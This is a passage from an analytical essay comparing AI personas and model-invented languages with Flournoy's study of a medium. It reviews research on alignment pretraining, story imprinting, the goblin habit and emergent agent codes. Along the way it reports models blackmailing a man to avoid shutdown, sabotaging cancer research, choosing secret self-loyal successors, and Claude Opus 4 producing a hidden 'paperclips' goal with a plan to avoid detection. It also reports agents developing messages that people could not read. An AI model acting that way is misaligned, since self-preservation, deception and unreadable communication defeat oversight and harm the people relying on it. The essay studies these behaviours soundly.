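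So the content of the pages mattered, but the models picked up the behaviour only when it came in the form of a chatbot's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the later training may attach an existing villain to the Assistant rather than create a new one. Their results fit this idea but don't show that these pages, or others like them, created the villain. Showing that would require training a model from scratch without any such pages.

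### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch to test whether training on text about dangerous AI makes a model more dangerous. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

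The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training:

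| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Flournoy could not raise a second Hélène Smith in a house without De Marlès, but this experiment comes close to that comparison. The models differed mainly in the documents about AI they were trained on, so those documents very probably caused the differences in their choices. The last column is the most useful, because the models were not trained on thousands of documents about those situations.

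The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Documents about badly behaved AI made little difference to the model's behavior in the situations they covered and none in others. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so a rate of 45% does not show that ordinary web text had made the model malicious. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but the filter took out about 9% of the pre-training data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents. They also trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much two models trained on the same text would have differed by chance.

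Some of the differences survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But after the same post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

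Anthropic has applied the same idea to much larger models. In a test with a fictional scenario, several companies' models had threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally encouraged this blackmail, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the post-training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The model treated an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on its training data, probably drawing on science-fiction AIs.

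They had two reasons for thinking so. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were playing somebody else. They also trained base models on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, and the models then misbehaved less. In the largest experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a mixture of such stories and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The benefits lasted through further training with rewards.

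This is good evidence that stories can change the Assistant's character, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might reduce it even if something else caused it. A small set of conversations in which the Assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

### Bees, crows and a Yale sweatshirt

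Villains and blackmail are so common in fiction that it is hard to know which story influenced a model. *Story Imprinting* describes experiments that avoid this problem by giving characters habits too odd to have come from anywhere else. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character suddenly started talking about bees whenever someone said "don't". In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows instead. The researchers swapped bees and crows in a second set of stories, in case one subject was easier to learn.

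Afterwards, when a user said "don't" in an ordinary conversation, the Assistant brought up the helpful character's subject about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When the researchers instructed the Assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits, and the persona it was presenting determined which one appeared.

The stories could also pass on preferences that no character stated. In another experiment, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator described the character's body language as either happy or reluctant. The researchers then offered the Assistant a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after the happy stories, 16% after the reluctant ones and 43% after neutral ones.

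In one experiment, the researchers wrote otherwise similar stories in which they varied the university named on sweatshirts, cups and diplomas. Although nobody had trained the Assistant to present itself as a Yale graduate, it adopted the habits of characters from universities like Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious universities.

These results support the view that a persona takes its parts from characters it resembles, which need not be AIs. In preliminary tests, stories about AI systems did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. But the results also complicate the persona selection theory. Hardly anyone in the original training data can have responded to the word "don't" with facts about bees, so the model did not simply select an existing character with this habit. It kept the usual Assistant, which still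 called itself an AI, and added the habit.

A small number of stories could be enough to change a model's behavior. Researchers trained another model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 stories, 100 of them about a helpful person who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. However, real training data contains far more text of other kinds. The stories about rival characters influenced a base model much less when the researchers mixed them with text more like ordinary training data.

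### A bakery in sixteen stories

The bee-loving Assistant was a new combination only because the researchers had planted the habit. It is harder to judge whether the characters and plots that models invent in ordinary use are new. One way is to ask a model for the same thing many times, which nobody could do with Hélène Smith and her accounts of Mars.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) applies this method to plots. In one set of 100 generated stories, 16 used a bakery as a landmark. A reader who saw only one of these stories would have no reason to find the bakery suspicious, and might admire it as a realistic touch. Larger plot elements also recurred, sometimes in a different order and in different words.

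*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims more broadly that different companies' models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time. The answers supposedly fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label the 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the weaver came only fourth:

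| Time is compared to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% |
| a sculptor | 18.4% |
| a pickpocket | 16.4% |
| a weaver | 13.6% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. There were also more than thirty rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it was an example that favored the original claim. The original study also didn't ask any people for metaphors, and many of them might have said "river" too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request often count as similar even when they express different ideas. After allowing for this, they still found some excess similarity, which they could reduce by changing the prompt.

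These studies examined plots and metaphors rather than personas, so they give only indirect evidence about characters. They also measure how much a model's inventions resemble each other, not how much they resemble the training data. The river is a very old metaphor that will appear many times in any model's training data. The pickpocket sounds more original, and perhaps it is, but it appeared in 123 of the 750 answers. A model could therefore give many users the same invention even if it appears in no book.

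### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models developed a habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Searching the web could not have revealed the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced only 2.5% of the answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

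OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality by having a program score answers for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the program tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same task that didn't. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but goblins became more common in other answers at almost the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also became too common, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

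This tracing is more complete than any in the Geneva case, because OpenAI had records of the rewards and could watch the habit grow. The company removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress the goblins.

The case also shows how a search for sources can mislead. The web must contain plenty of playful enthusiasts who like goblins, and an investigator who found one could easily have mistaken that person for the source of the model's persona. The training data probably supplied the word and the style, but post-training made them a habit. The goblins are therefore strong evidence that post-training can give a persona a trait, but they don't show that the trait was absent from the training data.

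### Could post-training make a new character?

Some people give post-training a larger role than the persona selection theory does. Marks and colleagues discuss several rival views. In the most extreme one, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes.

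An intermediate view is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer those questions as Bob. The chatbot as a whole would be deceptive even though neither Alice nor Bob had lied, and studying their characters would not explain why.

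The best argument that a language model could develop something new is that training with rewards can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games. They had no human characters to imitate, so a language model given enough of this training might also develop goals that belong to no character in its training data.

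Marks and colleagues reply that post-training usually rewards things that a knowledgeable, helpful person might say. A model that can already simulate such people can easily earn the reward without developing a different kind of mind. They admit that this argument may weaken as companies do more post-training.

They also report evidence against the strictest form of their own theory. One study found that a small share of internal features, under 1%, existed only after post-training, and that these often concerned refusals or questions about the model's emotions. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task the Assistant liked and one it disliked. In one example, the model assigned an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other, whereas the base model usually gave the two results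 about equal probabilities. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, as the shoggoth view implies, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

*LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when companies released the first proper chatbots, the training data contained no character quite like them. Developers wanted behaviour such as being friendly, truthful and careful about the company's reputation, and the model had to infer what sort of person would behave that way. The result seems to have been someone who always talks like a customer service representative. This supports the claim that the Assistant was a new combination, but every part of it could have come from people in the training data.

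The task is easier for more recent models because the web now contains many conversations with earlier chatbots. A trait that began in one company's post-training can turn up a year later in another model's training data, where a researcher may wrongly conclude that it came from people.

### Paperclips and Sivrouka

The closest parallel to Sivrouka is a goal that Claude Opus 4 produced when Marks and colleagues pushed it to confess one. They asked the model how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, a warning to be careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that nobody would detect this goal if it avoided the subject, and gave the user a bland, friendly answer.

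In a standard story about the dangers of AI, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything else in the world to do it. The researchers thought it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training had encouraged this goal. Few people would independently think of paperclips as a computer's secret goal, so the detail identifies its source, much as the prince and the fortress identified De Marlès.

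In both cases, a small borrowing was the basis for a larger invention. Smith took a few facts about Sivrouka and added a princess, a monkey, a love letter and a funeral pyre. The model took one goal and added a reason for secrecy and a plan for avoiding detection. Other people encouraged both inventions, since the sitters wanted to hear about past lives and the researchers had already written that there was a secret. The reply is therefore poor evidence that Claude had any such goal before the researchers asked.

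The evidence of exposure is much stronger than it was for De Marlès. The story of the paperclips appears in so many books, articles and forum posts that Claude had almost certainly read it, but for the same reason nobody can identify the document responsible. An experiment like that of Tice and colleagues could make this unnecessary. A developer could remove every mention of the story from the training data, train a new model and ask it for its secret goal. Another could replace the paperclips in the training data with umbrellas and check whether the model's answer involved umbrellas instead.

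## Languages invented by language models

Flournoy recognised Martian as disguised French because its grammar was French even where its words were new. Language models can also invent languages, and they can describe far more grammar than Hélène Smith could. A model can explain that Turkish puts the verb last and Welsh puts it first, but it may still use English grammar when writing in a language it has invented.

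### Building a language in stages

A model asked to invent a whole language in one prompt tends to produce much the same language each time. *ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the work into stages. A model decides on the sounds, then the grammar, then at least a hundred words, and finally translates English sentences. For the sounds and the grammar, the model first writes a checklist of ten features, such as the order of subject, verb and object, with several options for each. A random number generator picks the options, and the model writes a description to match. The system also prompts the model to look for contradictions and correct them.

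The researchers measured variety by comparing the languages on 16 basic features. To measure consistency, they had another model check ten translated sentences in each language against that language's own rules:

| Model | Variety, one prompt | Variety, in stages | Consistent sentences, one prompt | Consistent sentences, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 60% | 30% | 38% |
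| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 58% | 32% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 56% | 21% | 39% |

Variety here is the average share of features on which two languages differ. For 1,874 natural languages it is 43%, so the languages made in stages differed from each other more than natural ones do. The consistency scores are less certain. Two doctoral students in linguistics spent about 35 hours checking one model's languages, and their scores agreed moderately well with the automatic ones, but they could see the automatic results while they worked.

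The variety score depends on how the model described each language, while the consistency score depends on the sentences it wrote. Even the best model wrote flawed sentences almost half the time in languages it had just invented.

*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) describes a similar system called IASC. To choose the sounds, a model writes a small program that generates random words resembling those of a language such as Welsh. Its first attempt at Welsh lacked the sound spelled *ll*, which the model added after reviewing its output. For the grammar, the model changes English sentences one feature at a time, so that "the cat caught the fish" might become "caught the cat the fish" and then acquire endings for case and tense. The program supplies the words, and the model devises a spelling system and writes a short handbook.

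The model also named each language, and the names tended to match the alphabet the language was written in. Languages in Greek letters got names like Kallisti and Aethelian, and those in Cyrillic got names like Krylovik, although the researchers had combined the same grammars and sounds with every alphabet.

### Are rare patterns harder?

Taguchi and Sproat tested six models on 45 English sentences and nine sets of grammatical rules. Eight sets loosely followed real languages, and the ninth, which they called "hard", combined very unusual features. The average error score, covering both word order and endings, was 85 for the hard language and 28 for the easiest, which resembled Welsh.

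The hard language had a complicated system of prefixes as well as rare features, so rarity may not explain its score. Word order allows a fairer comparison, because a model can change the English order of subject, verb and object to put either the verb or the object first by moving a single phrase. Many languages put the verb first, but hardly any put the object first. Three models made no word-order mistakes with the Welsh-like and Arabic-like rules, which put the verb first and the subject second. Rare orders caused more errors, but the correlation was weak and the nine languages differed in many other ways.

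For the sentence "The children played in the park" in the hard language, GPT-4o-mini produced "park the in played children the", which is the English sentence backwards. Smith had similarly scrambled the words in ultra-Martian after Flournoy objected to their French order. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with four worked examples. It put the words in the right order with nearly all the right prefixes, but it kept a separate word for "in", although a prefix on "park" already expressed the location. Every model that produced an answer kept this "in".

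Such mistakes may not be permanent. The four examples reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error score across all nine languages from 54 to 15. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Flournoy's checks on two samples

Flournoy tested Martian by looking for word-for-word replacement, copied homonyms and copied idioms. Neither team tested its languages this way, but both printed sentences with a translation of each part, so readers can run the tests themselves.

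One IASC language, Zashuni, puts the verb first. "Sarah knew she had to help" becomes *tahuhanii Saraho tesoo zecuhani gogo wotoi*, or "knew Sarah she had to help". Both sentences have six words, and only the first verb has moved. The second clause should also begin with its verb, but it keeps the English order "she had". The translation also copies the English idiom "had to", since *zecu* means "have" and a new language has no obvious reason to express obligation with that verb.

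Zashuni copies English homonyms as well. *Gogo* stands for "to" in both "had to help" and "came up to Tom", though German *zu* also covers both uses. *Tasi* is better evidence because it stands for "for" in both "waiting for their sibling" and "thought for a moment", while after "wait" French would need no preposition and German would use *auf*.

The best evidence comes from another IASC language, Kethébik. Its word *kura* translates both the "so" of "so far" and the "so" that means "therefore", which French and German express with different words. In the sentence "We are going on vacation next week", the verb for "go" already has endings for the present tense and for "we", but a separate word, *strok*, follows it to translate the English "are". The language's ordinary verb for "to be" is *géche*, so the model created a separate word for this redundant "are". *Strok* resembles the meaningless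 *m* that Smith inserted to match the *t* in *reviendra-t-il*.

These traces are not surprising, because IASC makes its sentences by altering English ones. Taguchi and Sproat expected such traces and called their languages "too parasitic on English".

The full sample from Alper and colleagues looks much less like English. It has no articles, and verb prefixes show who is acting and who is affected, so "the child sees the dog" takes three words. "Where is my book?" uses a verb meaning "to exist in a place", and "the big dog is sleeping" becomes two clauses, "sleeps dog" and "it is big".

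| Flournoy's check | Martian | IASC samples | ConlangCrafter sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for one word | Nearly always, in French order | Often, with endings added and some words moved | No |
| Copied homonyms | *zé* for both uses of *le* | *kura* for both uses of "so" | None found |
| Copied idioms | *avoir de la peine à* | "had to", "came up to" | None found |
| Useless leftovers | *m* for the French *t* | *strok* for "are" | None found |

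The last column is based on only two translated sentences and the examples in the grammar, whereas Flournoy had forty texts. The sample is also inconsistent, since the grammar translates *tohoto* as "he runs", but the word later stands for "is" in "it is big".

A more revealing mistake concerns adjectives. They normally come before the noun, but must follow it if the noun contains an ejective, a consonant made with a burst of air from the closed throat and written with an apostrophe. The word for "dog", *jɔk'ɔ*, contains one and is marked in the vocabulary as triggering the rule. Yet the grammar gives "small dog" as *pɛlɛ jɔk'ɔ*, with the adjective first, on the grounds that the noun has no ejective. The model invented a rule unlike anything in English, then broke it by using the English order. But this is also the new language's normal order, so English may not have caused the mistake.

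Zashuni's word for "day", *deayi*, resembles the English word by accident, because a program formed the language's words by stringing sounds together at random. Victor Henry would surely have traced it to English. In the ConlangCrafter sample, *me* is "I", *hɛ* is "he" or "she", *muna* is "moon" and *sola* is "sun". The model generated these words itself, so it may have drawn on English and Latin, though some of the matches could be chance.

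### Knowing a rule and using it

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models could write in a strange language from a description alone. They listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in it. Other prompts listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. For three of the models, rare pairs made up 57–71% of all letter pairs in the typical new-language story. They made up 0.2–2.1% in the English stories, and none in English stories written without the list.

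These models generally used the right language, although a little of the strange one appeared in their English. A base model, Llama, hardly used the rare pairs. In other tasks, the models had to add irrelevant verbs or translate sentences under several unusual rules at once. Some answers matched the key exactly, but performance varied widely, and Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that the models' writing was still "strongly constrained by superficial plausibility".

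Models also find it harder to write invented languages than to read them. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, had 12 models translate between English and 21 languages invented by people, including Esperanto and Klingon. They scored each translation by its overlap with a reference text. These are the averages for the ten models whose weights anyone can download:

| Vocabulary | Into English | From English |
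|---|---|---|
| Adapted from real languages | 35.2 | 21.3 |
| Invented from scratch | 14.5 | 9.2 |

Models write English very well, which may account for part of the difference between the columns. The difference between the rows suggests that the models rely on words they already know. Volapük scored much lower than most languages with borrowed vocabularies, probably because its inventor altered the borrowed words heavily.

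These results suggest that a model can describe a foreign grammar correctly and still slip into a familiar one when it writes. Smith apparently knew of no alternative to French word order. A model can name several and usually keep to the one it has chosen, but small English words like "in" and "are" remain because nothing in the instructions draws attention to them. An invented language's sentences are therefore better evidence of its origins than its written grammar.

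### Codes made without human text

Some artificial agents develop a language without first learning an existing one. Researchers start with two untrained neural networks, a speaker and a listener, and reward them when the listener uses the speaker's message to identify the object the speaker was given. The messages are random at first and acquire meanings as the networks train.

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had neural networks send messages about a thousand objects, the most common of which came up a thousand times as often as the rarest. People give frequent meanings short words, such as "the" and "is", but the networks gave the most common objects the longest messages, often as long as the rules allowed. Long messages are easier for a listener to tell apart, and the training did not penalize length. When the researchers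 added a penalty for length, the networks gave common objects shorter messages, as people do.

Later researchers found other ways to get neural networks to use shorter messages for more frequent meanings. According to Galke and Raviv's *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), Rita and colleagues did this in 2020 by penalising long messages and having the listener try to guess the meaning before the message ended. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) reports a similar tendency after a change in what the networks were trained to optimise.

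The early codes also often lacked parts with their own meanings, such as "small", "cat" and "-s" in the English phrase "small cats". Galke and Raviv report that the most reliable remedy is to reset the networks periodically, so that new learners must learn the code. Codes with regular parts are easier to learn, so they survive.

From the start, Martian had two features of human languages. Smith used short words for the most common meanings, such as *é* for "to" and *ci* for "the", and she built her sentences from reusable words. The French words she was replacing were already short, and she had to pronounce the replacements. The networks' codes can work without these features, so Martian probably had them because its inventor was human and spoke French.

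Agents based on language models are closer to Smith, because they already know a language. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) points out that such agents attach arbitrary signals to meanings that their training has already organised. In the signalling game it describes, success depended on both what the agents could remember and how much they could send.

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a harder task. One agent could see the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien called the Veyru, and the other had the instructions for treating it. Each character in a message used up one second of the available time. The researchers had first tried a human patient, but the models used what they already knew about medicine instead of communicating.

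When the agents had 2,000 seconds, they kept to English. When they had 150 seconds and could discuss their methods between rounds, agents based on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 developed codes that people could not follow. Measured with an older model that predicts English text, these messages were about five times as surprising as those of agents with plenty of time and no discussions. The agents could also form and understand combinations they had never used before. Two weaker models did not invent codes, though weaker models could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

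These codes are further from ordinary English than Martian was from ordinary French in one respect, because Smith kept almost every French word in its place, while the agents had to save characters. But the surprise score cannot distinguish a new grammar from drastically shortened English. The regular parts could also come from the task, because each treatment specified things like a side of the cube, a strength and a duration. A version of Flournoy's test could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could have some pairs of agents start in English and others in Japanese, which puts the verb last, and then check whether the order of the parts in each code followed the pair's starting language.
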